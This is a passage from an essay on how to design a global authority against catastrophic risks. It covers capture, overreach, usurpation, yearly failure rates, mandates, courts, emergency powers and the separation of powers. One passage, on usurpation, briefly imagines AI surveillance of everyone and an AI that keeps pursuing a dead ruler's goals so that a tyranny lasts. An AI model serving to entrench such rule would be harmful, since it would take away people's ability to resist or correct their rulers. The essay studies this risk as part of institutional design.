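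In July 2002 Bustani took his case to the ILO Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes at international organizations. The judges set the decision aside in *Judgment No. 2232*, which Stanič (2004) dates to 16 July 2003. *Casenote*, a legal commentary, describes the ruling as a possible new direction in the law, because the judges had overruled the organization's highest political body. But Bustani had been out of office for more than a year by the time of the judgment, and he did not return.

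Whether this was capture depends on the motive, which the two sides dispute. Member states are the principals of such an organization, and they need some way to dismiss a bad head, since an official whom nobody can remove is also a danger. Removal becomes capture when one state gets rid of an official for reasons unrelated to the organization's purpose. The vote alone can't settle whether this was capture, because many states may go along with a powerful one. In either case, Bustani's successors could see that a fixed term had not protected him and that his court victory had come too late to keep him in office.

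Capture can also work from inside. The World Bank published *Doing Business*, an annual ranking of countries by how easy it was to run a company there, until 2021, when lawyers it had hired reported that staff had altered the data for China and several other countries. They attributed the China changes to pressure from senior managers, who were trying to raise more capital from member states, including China. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive when China's data was changed, disputed the findings. If the lawyers were right, a member state's influence reached the data through managers who wanted its support.

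A company or state could capture a global authority and use it for its own ends. A company could use it to ban a rival's product as too dangerous, and a state could use its inspectors as spies. Founders could look for capture by checking whether rich and powerful members get fewer inspections or milder findings than other states with similar laboratories.

### What weak organizations can show

None of these organizations has a police force or an arsenal, and all of them depend on their members for money. They are still good evidence that a written purpose and a professional staff aren't enough to keep an organization to its task. Barnett and Finnemore also found that many of them survive repeated failure, even though states might be expected to close an organization that doesn't work.

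The record of international organizations is a worse guide to how often a global authority would fail, because some of their failures come from weakness. Barnett and Finnemore report the political scientist Robert Keohane's remark that international organizations often adopt policies because they are weak and have no autonomy. An authority that could compel its members would be harder to bully, but also far more valuable to control. Judging by the record of weak organizations could therefore lead us to overestimate or underestimate the risk of capture.

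We can learn almost nothing about usurpation from these international organizations, because controlling a trade secretariat would not let anyone rule the world. Their cases of overreach are only mild, such as the International Monetary Fund's advice in Asia, which harmed people its economists were trying to help. National governments are a closer comparison for both, although even the most powerful government, unlike a singleton, has had foreign rivals.

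### Overreach

Some of Bostrom's critics argue that an authority could be very dangerous even if it stayed loyal to its purpose. Suppose its officials sincerely want to prevent catastrophes for as long as humanity lasts. They can do this only while they hold power, so a threat to their power looks to them like a threat to humanity. According to the critics, this would give the officials reason to do three things.

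The officials would have reason to suppress dissent, because many people would hate living under constant surveillance. The critics think it likely that at least 15 percent of the population would strongly resist. Officials could jail or kill the organizers and blame hardship on some unpopular group.

Officials who already license technology would also have reason to use that power to forbid harmless inventions that might create a new class of rivals. In feudal Europe, the critics say, merchants and industrialists grew rich as a new class and then demanded a share of political power from the landowners.

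Finally, the people running the authority would have reason to build the dangerous things they forbid to everyone else. To stay ahead of any rebellion, they would want the best weapons and surveillance, including artificial intelligence that watches everybody. They might also look for new means of destruction because nobody else had them.

The argument about dissent has the most historical support, because governments have killed and jailed dissenters many times. The argument about stagnation is weaker, because a stagnant economy also makes people angry, and officials who wanted a quiet population might do better by making it rich. An authority without rival states would need fewer weapons than a great power does today, unless it feared that a large region would break away.

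Whether mass killing counts as a catastrophe the authority must prevent depends on how the founders word its mandate. Bostrom's threshold for devastation is now about 1.2 billion deaths, while a purge that killed 1 percent of humanity would kill 80 million. If the mandate were only to prevent devastation, a loyal official who believed the purge would make devastation less likely could carry it out in good faith.

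The argument assumes an authority that watches everyone and has to stay supreme forever. An authority with narrower powers would have less reason to do these things. If it inspected only uranium enrichment plants and laboratories that handle the worst pathogens, most people would hardly notice it, and its officials wouldn't need to control the rest of the economy. An authority due to close after 20 years would also have less future power to protect. The critics partly agree, as they think moderate policing of the riskiest technologies could reduce the danger without the overreach they fear.

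But limits have drawbacks. Bostrom warns that narrow measures protect against only some of the possible dangers, and perhaps only for a while. The officials of a temporary authority would also be tempted to conclude, shortly before it was due to close, that the danger had not passed. So the argument about overreach is strong against a permanent authority with power over everyone, but fairly weak against an inspectorate for a few kinds of plant.

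### Usurpation

People who usurp the authority don't need to pretend to follow its mandate. Writers worry most about a permanent totalitarian world government that demands complete obedience from everyone. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) estimated a 5 percent chance that such a government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand years.

In a post on Econlib (2005), Caplan asks whether it was luck that the worst totalitarian regimes have been short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than 13 years, and the Soviet Union and China both became much less murderous after Stalin and Mao died. He thinks the survival of such a regime depends on succession, because the next leader may not believe in the system. As long as freer countries exist, the regime has to let its future leaders learn from them, which weakens their faith in the system, or fall behind. A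 world government would have no freer countries outside it, so its rulers could shut out such influences without falling behind anyone.

This is a good reason to think that a world tyranny would last longer than a national one, but it doesn't justify 5 percent or any other figure. Caplan admits in another Econlib post that his answer involves "guesswork".

His estimate also depends heavily on how many countries there are. According to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, he puts the chance at 0.1 percent if the number of independent countries doesn't fall over the thousand years, and at 25 percent if it falls to one. These figures fit his overall estimate of 5 percent only if he thinks the chance of the world becoming one country is at most 20 percent, because 20 percent of 25 percent is already 5 percent.

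Caplan's 25 percent includes the case where the number of countries falls to one because a tyrant conquers the rest, so it shouldn't be read as the risk of founding a global authority. A global authority could also leave every country in existence while controlling their most dangerous weapons. It isn't clear whether Caplan's 25 percent, his 0.1 percent or something in between would apply to such an authority.

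80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, made its own rough estimate for the next century by multiplying three guesses: a 25 percent chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25 percent chance that somebody tries it, and a 5 percent chance that the attempt succeeds. The result is about 0.3 percent, but it would be about 1.3 percent if an attempt had a 20 percent chance of success. Caplan's 5 percent, spread evenly over ten centuries, comes to about 0.5 percent per century. The similarity between 0.3 and 0.5 percent is weak support for either estimate, since both are guesses and they don't measure quite the same thing.

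The analysis by 80,000 Hours is more useful for its account of how a totalitarian regime could last than for its numerical estimate. Foreign enemies, resistance at home and the death of the leader have ended such regimes. A global authority might already have removed the foreign enemies. If it had built a surveillance system to find terrorists, a usurper could use the same system to find the resistance. Autonomous weapons would replace soldiers, who sometimes refuse to fire on their own people. An artificial intelligence that kept pursuing a ruler's goals after his death might solve the problem of succession.

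A usurper might still want to prevent some catastrophes, if only to preserve the world it rules. Bayesian Investor's *Global catastrophic risks* (2008), a review of the book that contains Caplan's chapter, reports his claim that totalitarian regimes are less likely to foresee disasters but in some ways better equipped to deal with those they take seriously. Even if that is right, the usurper would protect people only from the dangers it noticed and took seriously.

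### How long the authority would have to hold out

Even a small chance of failure each year adds up. Suppose the authority has the same chance *p* every year of permanently leaving its purpose in any of the five ways. The chance that it still keeps to its purpose after *n* years is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Yearly chance of lasting departure | Still on purpose after 100 years | Still on purpose after 1,000 years |
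|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% |

An authority with a 1 percent chance each year of leaving its purpose is more likely than not to have left it within 70 years. For a 90 percent chance of keeping to its purpose for a thousand years, the yearly chance of leaving can be no more than about one in 10,000. That limit covers all five failures combined, so if they were equally likely, each could have a chance of only about one in 50,000 a year.

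Nothing in the record of international organizations suggests that anyone knows how to build something so reliable. *Death of international organizations*, a study covering 1815 to 2015, found that more than a third of the intergovernmental organizations created in that period had died. Even if all of them had been founded in 1815, producing that result would take a constant death rate of about 0.2 percent a year. Most are much younger, so the true rate must have been higher. Dying is different from departing from a purpose, since one organization may close because it has finished its work and another may outlive its purpose by decades. But 0.2 percent is already 20 times the highest rate acceptable for an authority meant to last a thousand years.

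The yearly chance that the authority leaves its purpose is probably not constant. It might be highest in the early years, because nobody has tested the rules and the founders are still fighting over posts. Suppose the chance is 1 percent a year for the first 50 years and 0.01 percent a year after that. The authority then has a 60 percent chance of still serving its purpose after a century and a 55 percent chance after a thousand years. In that case, almost all the danger comes in the first 50 years, so the founders should spend most of their effort then.

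The rate could also rise. People who remember the disaster that led to the authority will die, and better surveillance will make it easier to seize power and keep it. If the yearly chance is 0.1 percent for the first century and 1 percent for the second, the authority has a 90 percent chance of getting through the first century but only a 33 percent chance of getting through both. In that case, a good first century wouldn't justify relaxing. The little evidence available doesn't favor either pattern. Gray found no significant link between the age of a trade organization and whether it was alive, but the organizations she studied had existed for only 19 years on average.

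Founders won't know the rate, and using an average would mislead them. Suppose they think it equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.01 percent a year. At the average of about 0.5 percent, an authority would have less than a 1 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. The correct estimate is about 45 percent, because there is an even chance that the rate is the low one, and at that rate the authority would probably last.

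The authority might not need to last a thousand years. If its task is to get the world through 50 dangerous years, until cheap vaccines or better defenses arrive, a 0.1 percent chance of straying each year gives it a 95 percent chance of keeping to its purpose throughout. At 1 percent a year, the chance is still 60 percent. But these figures are reassuring only if the authority closes at the end of its 50 years.

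## Write the mandate and let a court enforce it

Officials need a mandate to know what their job is, and judges need one to decide when an official has exceeded it, but the same wording may not suit both. A mandate to "prevent catastrophes" leaves officials free to deal with whatever comes up, but a judge could hardly ever find that they had exceeded it.

### A list, a purpose or a target

The most cautious founders would list the acts the authority may perform. Bostrom suggests several measures against engineered diseases that would fit on such a list: background checks for staff in some laboratories, licenses for amateur biologists, and a rule that only a few closely monitored companies may make DNA to order. An official who did anything else would plainly be acting without permission. States nervous about joining would also know what they were agreeing to.

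A list fails when a danger appears that nobody foresaw. Founders writing in 1950 could have listed uranium mines and reactors but not companies that make DNA to order, since nobody yet knew its structure. Amending a treaty takes years, and Bostrom warns that officials might have only hours or days of notice. They would then have to stretch their existing powers or watch the danger grow.

A mandate that states a general purpose avoids this. It might tell the authority to prevent the release of pathogens that could start a pandemic, and leave the means to its officials. Powers that the purpose requires but the text doesn't mention are called implied powers. Six countries founded the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 to run a common market in those goods, with an executive called the High Authority. In 1956 the Community's court accepted that the High Authority had some independence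 in choosing the measures needed to reach the treaty's objectives, according to CVCE's *The legality of acts*, a summary of European case law.

That was sensible, because no drafter can foresee every measure. But almost anything might help to prevent a pandemic, including control of travel, farming, schools and the press, and each extension can look like a small step from the last. European judges restrain this with a proportionality test. Officials must choose the least burdensome suitable measure, and its harm must not be out of proportion to its aim.

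Founders could instead set a measurable goal, such as keeping deaths from engineered pathogens below 10,000 a year. Officials could choose their own methods, and anyone could check the result. Such a target would discourage managers from counting visits to harmless laboratories as progress.

The economist Robin Hanson designed futarchy, a form of government built around measurable goals. Clearer Thinking's podcast episode with him, *Systems of governance built on prediction markets* (2023), introduces the idea. People vote on what counts as success, then bet on which policies would achieve it, and the government adopts the policies that bettors expect to do best. Hanson once hoped that a world government run this way, and tied to some widely shared long-term goal, might keep civilization from collapsing.

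In *Beware Competent World Govt*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson admits that he had missed the most worrying case, a competent world government with the wrong goal. He thinks present forms of government are too incompetent at that scale to be an immediate worry, and that a world government built on them probably wouldn't last long. Futarchy might last, and if its goal were to preserve itself for as long as possible while pleasing its residents, it might be very good at preventing rivals from emerging. Meanwhile the culture could drift until humanity shrank "comfortably toward extinction".

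Hanson's second post, *Dangers of Competent Governance*, also on Overcoming Bias, explains why he expects culture to go wrong. Weak governments leave room for competition, which weeds out habits that don't work. Strong governments can do without much competition, so bad habits survive. He consoles himself that places with good goals would eventually do better than places with bad ones, though the transition might be painful. But under a single world government, there would be no separately governed places to do better.

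The warning depends on futarchy working far better than any existing government, which nobody has shown. Hanson's theory of cultural drift is also speculative. But his main point holds for any measurable goal, because the better the authority pursues the goal, the more a mistake in the goal matters. A court couldn't correct the mistake, since officials who met the goal would have done what the mandate required.

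Since nobody can count the catastrophes that an authority prevents, the target would have to be an estimate of risk, and whoever produced the estimate would have great influence over the authority. Betting markets would be little help in estimating the risk of extinction, because people who bet on it could never collect their winnings.

Founders can combine the three. It is hard to foresee every danger, but there are only so many ways to coerce people, such as entering a building, seizing equipment, closing a business, reading messages or arresting someone. A mandate could therefore state its purpose in general terms, list the coercive powers it grants and forbid all others. Targets would then be useful for reporting but would give nobody extra power.

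### Bostrom's narrow version

Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns and to solve international problems that could devastate civilization. He includes among these problems wars between great powers, arms races in weapons of mass destruction, potential black-ball technologies, and the worst tragedies of the commons.

He offers this as a statement of what his argument supports, and a drafter would have to tighten it for a treaty. Nearly everyone might condemn a harmless act, such as the rites of a small and unpopular sect. Even if the threshold were 99 percent of humanity, an act could count as near-universally condemned while almost 80 million people defended it. It would be safer to let the authority police individuals only for acts that nearly everyone condemns and that could also contribute to devastation.

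The mandate would also need to define the word "potential" more precisely, because almost any new technology is potentially dangerous. It could require officials, before they regulate a technology, to publish an account of how it might devastate civilization. They might have to keep some details secret, since a full account could serve as instructions, but judges could read them in private.

A harder problem is that both conditions limit what the authority may prevent, but not how it may do so. Almost everybody condemns making a pandemic virus, but far fewer people would condemn the ordinary activities that officials might want to ban to prevent it.

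### Acting outside a power and misusing one

A pathogen inspector who arrests a tax evader is acting outside her powers. If she closes a dangerous-looking laboratory because its owner gives money to the opposition, she is misusing a power she does have. Judges can rule on the arrest by comparing it with the mandate, but to rule on the closure they have to find out why she did it.

The idea of misuse of powers comes from French administrative law. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) adopted it in Article 33, which let member states ask the Community's court to annul a decision for lack of competence, a serious procedural fault, a breach of the treaty or related law, or "abuse of power", as CVCE translates it.

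Judges could review the conclusions that the High Authority drew from economic facts only if someone alleged that it had abused its powers or clearly misread the law. Companies could usually challenge only decisions about themselves, but they could also challenge a general rule if they believed that it involved an abuse affecting them. In 1958 the Court of Justice of the European Coal and Steel Community read this exception narrowly in *Société d'Électro-chimie*, requiring a company to show that the High Authority had misused its powers toward that company in particular.

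The same grounds, now called "misuse of powers", appear in Article 263 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2012), on EUR-Lex. Member states and the main EU institutions can sue without showing that an act affects them. A private person usually has to show that the act concerns them directly and individually, although the rule is looser for some regulations that need no further measures to take effect. Alleging misuse no longer gives companies a special right to sue. Everyone has two months to sue.

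Misuse is hard to prove. Lexploria, a legal database, gives the test from a judgment on state aid, which requires objective, relevant and consistent evidence that the sole or main purpose of the measure was not the stated one. The authority itself holds most of this evidence. Mixed motives can also pass the test, so an inspector moved slightly more by worry about a virus than by dislike of the laboratory's owner would be protected. And a group may have no single purpose. The High Authority had nine members and decided by majority, so five could have voted for the same measure for five different reasons.

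One of the rare successes is *Giuffrida v Council*, on which the European Court of Justice ruled in September 1976. Sawma (2005) describes how the Council of the European Communities set unusual qualifications for a post in regional policy so that only one man, Emilio Martino, could get it. A rival candidate, Giuffrida, sued, and the judges annulled the appointment. Giuffrida could use the job requirements themselves as evidence, an advantage that most people who suspect misuse lack.

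Another form of misuse may be easier to prove. In a case about organic farming, also on Lexploria, the judges applied the term to a measure whose main purpose was to evade a procedure that the treaty prescribed. Founders can use this by prescribing a demanding procedure for each dangerous power. If officials then choose an easier one, there will be a record of that choice even without evidence of their motives.

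Success rates in real cases vary widely with who sues and over what. *Winners and losers in Luxembourg* (Tridimas and Gari, 2010) counted rulings by the two main EU courts from 2001 to 2005. At the lower court, where most plaintiffs were companies, 36 percent of challenges to individual decisions succeeded at least in part, compared with 6 percent of challenges to general rules. Private individuals won one in ten of their cases there. At the higher court, member states won 26 percent of their cases and EU institutions won 75 percent, though the institutions brought only 12.

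These figures don't show how often officials broke the law. A low success rate could mean that officials obeyed the law, judges were timid or plaintiffs brought weak cases. Tridimas and Gari point out that the rate tends to correct itself, because plaintiffs who see others win will try riskier claims. But the gap between decisions and general rules is still a warning for founders, because a global authority's most dangerous acts would probably be rules that apply to everyone.

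Courts help even less against inaction. Tridimas and Gari found 13 lawsuits over a failure to act, all against the European Commission, and none succeeded. In most, the judges refused to hear the case or dropped it because the Commission had by then stated a position. The 1951 treaty let plaintiffs challenge two months of silence in court as a refusal. But an authority can answer within two months and still do nothing. If an inspector reports a dangerous laboratory, the mandate should require officials to close it within a fixed time or publish their reasons for leaving it open, and let judges review those reasons.

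### Four rulings on the powers of global bodies

International judges have seldom had to decide whether a global body exceeded its mandate. Four rulings show how differently they have gone about it.

**Certain Expenses (1962).** The United Nations had sent peacekeepers to Suez in 1956 and to the Congo in 1960. The Soviet Union and France objected to how this had been done and refused to pay some of the costs. The General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether these were expenses of the organization, which members have to share. The judges advised, by nine votes to five, that they were, but the two countries still didn't pay. The judges reasoned that one should presume the UN has the power to take action that appears appropriate to one of its stated purposes. They also noted that the UN Charter contains no procedure for testing whether the UN's acts are valid, so each organ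 must, at least in the first place, judge its own powers.

This presumption would be dangerous in a global authority. The UN's purposes include maintaining peace and solving economic, social and humanitarian problems, and almost any government program could appear appropriate to one of them. The presumption did less harm at the UN because members could refuse to pay or send troops. An authority with its own taxes and police wouldn't need their money or troops, so its founders should require officials to show that they have any power they claim.

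**The World Health Organization's question (1996).** The World Health Organization asked the World Court whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health and the environment. By 11 votes to three, the judges refused to answer. They said the organization could treat the victims and prepare for an attack, but the effects on health would be the same whether or not the attack was legal. They added that states give each specialized agency limited powers, and that arms control belonged to other parts of the UN. On the same day, the court answered a similar question from the General Assembly.

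Here the judges read a broad purpose narrowly. The organization's constitution gives it the objective of the highest possible level of health for all peoples, which nuclear war would undermine. But the judges could refuse partly because another body could ask the question. If a singleton had only one authority, judges could not tell it that a problem was another body's responsibility. This is a reason to make different agencies responsible for different dangers, even if they all answer to one government.

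**Tadić (1995).** Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb, was on trial for crimes against prisoners and civilians in Bosnia. He argued that the UN Security Council had no power to create the tribunal that was trying him, since the UN Charter doesn't mention criminal courts. The trial judges said they couldn't review an act of the Council. The appeal judges disagreed, holding that a court must be able to decide whether it has jurisdiction and that the Council's powers, though wide, have legal limits. They then found that creating the tribunal was within those limits, because the Charter's list of measures short of force only gives examples.

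The ruling established that a court may examine the body that created it, but it is weak evidence that a court would rule against that body, because the judges would have abolished their own jobs by agreeing with Tadić. Founders should create the court in the mandate itself, so that its existence doesn't depend on any act of the authority it reviews.

**Kadi (2008).** In October 2001 a Security Council committee put Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, on a list of people it associated with al-Qaeda. The European Union froze his assets because the UN required it. Nobody showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing. A lower EU court ruled that it had almost no power to review a measure that carried out the Council's orders. In 2008 the European Court of Justice overturned that ruling and annulled the EU regulation as it applied to him. It held that EU law must respect basic rights, including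 the rights to a hearing and to judicial review, even when it carries out a UN decision. The court didn't claim any power over the Security Council.

Kadi's victory was slow. The judges kept the freeze in place for up to three months so that the EU could correct its procedure, and the EU listed him again within that time. He sued again and won again, but by the time the last appeal ended in 2013, the UN had taken him off its own list. As Tridimas and Gari observe, EU judges annulled several such measures because of faulty procedure, sometimes more than once for the same organization.

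Of these four challenges to a global body's powers, Kadi's did the most to restrain the body it challenged. He won it in a court that the body hadn't created and didn't control. A singleton might have no such court, in which case someone would have to build an equivalent inside it and give the authority a reason to obey.

### How a mandate grows without an amendment

Under the UN Charter, the Security Council can take binding measures when it finds a threat to the peace. For decades it mostly used this power to deal with particular conflicts and states. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, it adopted Resolution 1373, which required every country to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' assets and deny them safe haven. The resolution had no end date and didn't define terrorism, so governments could apply it to whomever their own laws called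 terrorists. A treaty with many of the same rules already existed, but only a handful of states had ratified it.

Resolution 1540, from April 2004, required every country to pass and enforce laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons out of the hands of private groups. The Council set up a committee with a two-year term to follow progress. It has renewed the committee several times, most recently until November 2032.

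In both cases 15 countries made general law for the whole world. Nobody amended the Charter, and no court ruled on whether "threat to the peace" could be read that broadly. There was a good case for acting. Terrorists had just killed nearly 3,000 people, and in early 2004 the world had learned of a Pakistani scientist's network that sold nuclear technology. Negotiating a treaty could have taken years, and any country could have declined to join. Resolution 1540 deals with almost exactly the danger that worries Bostrom. Its requirements are also modest, since each country writes its own laws.

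An authority allowed to legislate for a good reason could later do so for a poor one. Founders could therefore separate the power to deal with a particular danger from the power to make lasting rules for everyone. An executive might order one laboratory to close, while a rule for all laboratories would need a larger assembly's approval, definitions of its key terms and an expiry date.

### Emergencies

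An emergency gives officials their best excuse to go beyond the mandate, and sometimes they are right to do so. If a blog post explained how anyone could make a deadly virus, few people would want to wait for an assembly to meet before officials acted. Founders therefore have to decide who may declare an emergency, how long it may last and who may end it.

The person who gains emergency powers shouldn't be the only one who decides they are necessary. But the head of the authority may be the only person who can act in time. One solution is to let the head declare an emergency that ends after 72 hours unless an independent council has approved it.

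South Africa's constitution has a good rule for limiting how long a state of emergency lasts. An emergency can last at most 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for no more than three months at a time. The first extension needs a simple majority, and later ones need 60 percent. Courts can rule on whether the declaration and each extension are valid. The higher threshold for later extensions makes it harder for an emergency to become normal. But a pandemic can last for years, and a minority might then demand favors in return for its votes.

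Who may end an emergency matters as much as who may start one. In August 1990 the Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq with no end date. Lifting them took a new resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto, and the main sanctions stayed until 2003. If they had needed renewal every year, any one of the five could have ended them by vetoing the renewal. The voting rule would have been the same, but without agreement the sanctions would have lapsed instead of continuing.

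The body that can end an emergency needs protection from whoever declared it. In July 1930 the German parliament voted to cancel President Hindenburg's emergency decrees, as the constitution allowed. He then dissolved parliament and reissued them. Emergency powers should therefore never include dismissing the council, closing the court, postponing elections or extending a term of office.

### A ban on encryption

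Suppose an authority over dangerous pathogens learns that a group has been using encrypted messages, which only the sender and receiver can read, to share instructions for making a virus. The authority orders every messaging company in the world to stop offering encryption that its officials can't break. Billions of people use such encryption, including doctors, journalists and the authority's critics. A civil liberties group takes the order to court.

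The judges first ask whether the authority had the power to make it. The answer depends on how the founders wrote the mandate.

| Mandate | Is the ban within it? |
|---|---|
| List of permitted acts | No, unless the founders listed it |
| General purpose with implied powers | Probably, because reading messages would help officials to catch people planning a release |
| Measurable goal | Yes, if the ban would lower the measured risk, since privacy isn't part of the measure |
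| Bostrom's narrow version | Yes if the near-universal condemnation has to be of releasing a virus, no if it has to be of encryption itself |

Under the general purpose, the judges could follow *Certain Expenses* and presume that the ban is valid because it appears to serve the purpose. Or they could follow the ruling on the World Health Organization and decide that a health agency has no authority to regulate messages. A mandate based on Bostrom's version should prevent this uncertainty by stating that the authority may ban an act only if nearly everyone condemns the act itself.

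If the ban survives, the group can claim misuse of powers. A memo in which the head of the authority complained about critics who organize by encrypted message would help a great deal. Without one, the group might show that the ban began a month before an election, or that only three of the first 400 investigations to use it involved pathogens. The judges might still conclude that officials acted mainly out of fear of a virus. The group would have a better chance if the mandate required the assembly's approval for any rule about communications, and officials had avoided seeking it by calling the ban an inspection measure.

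The ban is easiest to challenge as disproportionate. The authority could screen DNA orders and license the machines that make DNA, which would hinder the same attackers without exposing everyone's messages. Officials would reply that screening misses people who already have what they need. The judges would also have to consider what officials might do without the ban. Bostrom notes that an authority with cameras everywhere wouldn't need to break codes, since it could watch what people type. A court that struck down the ban but allowed the cameras would have made things worse.

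The group might never get this far, because the ban is a general rule and, under the EU's approach, private plaintiffs would struggle to show that it concerned them individually. The mandate should therefore let anyone whose rights a rule restricts challenge it. The court also needs to act quickly. Under the 1951 treaty, a lawsuit didn't suspend a decision unless the court ordered a suspension. If the same were true here and the case took as long as Kadi's first one, officials could read the world's messages for almost seven years before the court ruled against them.

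An emergency could change the result. If officials had good evidence that the group would release a virus within days, judges might reasonably let them read the suspects' messages at once, and perhaps weaken encryption for everyone for 72 hours. After that, messaging companies could restore encryption unless the council voted to keep the restriction. But nobody could restore the secrecy of messages already copied, so the mandate should also require officials to delete everything unrelated to the attack.

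## Choose who controls the authority and divide its powers

A court can strike down a ban on encryption, but somebody has to appoint the judges, set their pay and decide whether to dismiss the official who ordered the ban. Whoever makes these decisions is the authority's real principal, even if the mandate names someone else.

### Whom the authority answers to

Member states usually control an international authority, because they sign the treaty and pay the staff. Founders then have to decide how many votes each state gets. In the UN General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Countries with less than a tenth of the world's population can form a two-thirds majority in the Assembly. The International Monetary Fund gives richer countries more votes. The United States has about 16 percent of the votes and can block the most important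 decisions alone, because they need 85 percent. Under either system, the authority answers to governments that it may have to inspect.

The world's people could choose the authority's leaders instead. *Preliminary Draft of a World Constitution* (Hutchins, Borgese and colleagues, 1948), drawn up by a committee in Chicago, placed sovereignty in the people of the world, who would elect one delegate per million inhabitants to a Federal Convention. Delegates would vote as individuals, not in national blocs. Today there would be more than 8,000 of them, meeting for 30 days every third year, which would leave little time to supervise the leaders they elected. Delegates from countries without free elections would probably vote as their rulers wished, so part of the assembly would still represent governments.

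Future people can't vote, so someone living has to speak for them. In 2001, Israel's parliament created the post of commissioner for future generations, with the right to examine bills and comment on them. When the first commissioner's term ended in 2006, parliament didn't appoint a successor. A commissioner whom nobody could remove would be less vulnerable to such decisions, but nobody could disprove his guesses about what people will want in 300 years.

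Founders might therefore want the authority to answer only to its purpose, as the trustees of a hospital fund do. The trustees must spend the money on the hospital, even if the donor's grandchildren want it back. A global authority like this would take orders from nobody, and only its own officials and judges could decide what the purpose required.

### Instructions or independence

So far "agent" has meant anyone who carries out a task for someone else. Some agents, such as ambassadors, work under instructions. A trustee is an agent whom the principal has made independent, usually because he doesn't trust his own future judgment.

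Central banks are the best-known example. A government facing an election is tempted to cut interest rates because the extra jobs and spending come before the higher prices. In 1997 the British government handed the power to set interest rates to the Bank of England, where a nine-member committee makes the decision. The government still sets the inflation target, now 2 percent. If inflation misses the target by more than one percentage point, the bank's governor has to explain why in a public letter. From the 1950s to the 1980s, rich countries with more independent central banks had lower inflation, though voters who dislike inflation may also be more willing to accept such a bank.

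Preventing catastrophes involves the same temptation. Closing a laboratory eliminates jobs this year, while the pandemic it prevents might have come in 20 years or never. But this kind of independence calls for more care than a central bank's. Prevented catastrophes are harder to measure than inflation. And a parliament can take back control of interest rates by passing a law because central bankers have no police, but an authority that has police could resist.

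Close control over an authority's officials reduces the risk of usurpation and overreach, while independence reduces the risk of inaction and capture by a member state. Suppose an assembly of member states can dismiss the head of inspections at any time. She would find it hard to turn her inspectors against the assembly, but the assembly could make her leave a dangerous laboratory open until after an election. If she instead had a 15-year term and her own tax revenue, she could close the laboratory, but she could also ignore the assembly when it told her to stop.

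James Madison, who helped draft the US Constitution, argued in *The Federalist 51* (1788) that a power that doesn't depend on society, such as a hereditary king, can't be relied on to protect minorities. He called this protection a "precarious security" because such a ruler might side with an unjust majority or turn against everyone.

Founders can reduce the conflict by giving different officials different amounts of independence. Inspectors and scientists who only report what they find could have long terms, a budget fixed years ahead and freedom from instructions about particular cases. They could still mislead people, but they would have no power to arrest anyone. Officials who command armed units should have short terms and depend on others for money. The assembly would write general rules but have no say over individual laboratories. It could dismiss the chief inspector only after a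 court had approved, so that she wouldn't win her case too late to matter, as José Bustani did.

This still leaves the inspectors with considerable power, because the more reliably others act on their reports, the more a report works like an order.

### Madison's separation of powers

Madison wanted to divide the government into parts that could resist one another. Critics of the proposed US Constitution complained that it mixed the powers of making laws, carrying them out and judging cases. In *The Federalist 47* (1788), Madison agreed that putting all three powers in the same hands was the very definition of tyranny, even if the people holding them were elected. A ruler who makes and enforces the laws can write oppressive ones for his own use, and a judge who also makes the laws can decide cases however he likes.

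But Madison denied that the three powers had to be completely separate. The critics relied on the French philosopher Montesquieu, whose model was Britain, where the king could veto laws and appointed the judges. Madison took him to mean that nobody who holds the whole of one power should also hold the whole of another. Several American states' constitutions declared that the powers must stay separate, but all of them mixed the powers to some extent.

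The declarations hadn't worked well either. Madison, in *The Federalist 48* (1788), called written boundaries "parchment barriers" and gave evidence from two states. Virginia's constitution separated the powers, but the legislature controlled the pay of the judges and the executive. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, complained that the legislature had decided disputes that belonged in court and was making a habit of directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official council reviewed the government's conduct in 1783 and 1784. It found that the legislature had passed many laws without first printing them for the public, had violated the right to trial by jury, and had changed judges' salaries that the constitution required to be fixed.

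Madison concluded that officials in each branch need the means to resist the other branches and a personal motive to do it. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. He thought officials in one branch should have as little say as possible in appointing those in another, and no control over their pay. He made an exception to the rule on appointments for judges, because the people choosing them need to recognize legal skill, and a judge with a permanent post soon stops feeling dependent on whoever appointed him.

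In a global authority, one body could make the rules, another could inspect laboratories, an executive could close them, and a court could hear appeals. If the executive closed a laboratory that the inspectors had found safe, the inspectors would have reason to testify against the executive, because their standing depends on people taking their findings seriously.

The scheme fails when officials are more loyal to something other than their own branch. Members of the US Congress often defend a president of their own party against Congress, and a loyal bloc of states could have the same effect in a global authority. Dividing power helps, but it clearly isn't enough. The United States has gone more than two centuries without a dictator, but several Latin American countries with similar constitutions have had repeated coups.

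### What changes at world scale

Madison thought a large country would be safer than a small one, because it contains so many different interests that a majority would seldom unite to oppress anybody. The world has more interests than any country, and even India and China together make up only about 35 percent of its people. But his argument is about majorities, and size does less to protect people from a small, well-organized group. Such a group can keep a benefit like farm subsidies because its members each gain a lot, while the cost is spread over so many people that few have much reason to fight it.

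The most dangerous branch of a global authority would probably be the executive, because it would have the police, the surveillance files and perhaps the weapons. Founders should therefore put the strongest checks there. Madison worried most about legislatures, because the American states had weak governors and their legislatures controlled the pay of officials in the other branches, but he accepted that under a hereditary monarch the executive was the danger.

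Madison also relied on dividing power between the states and the federal government, and then again within each, so that the two levels could check each other. Member states could check a global authority in the same way, but only if they keep enough power to resist it. If that includes nuclear weapons, the danger of nuclear war remains. A compromise would be to leave them their courts, taxes, police and ordinary armed forces, and to have local police carry out most of the authority's orders. The police could then refuse outrageous orders, but they could also refuse justified ones, such as an order to close a laboratory that employs their relatives.

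A singleton also has no outsiders to correct it, and its people have nowhere to emigrate. Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately keep a variety of societies within it to partly make up for this. That would help only if people had a right to move between these societies and the authority had no power to make the societies all alike.

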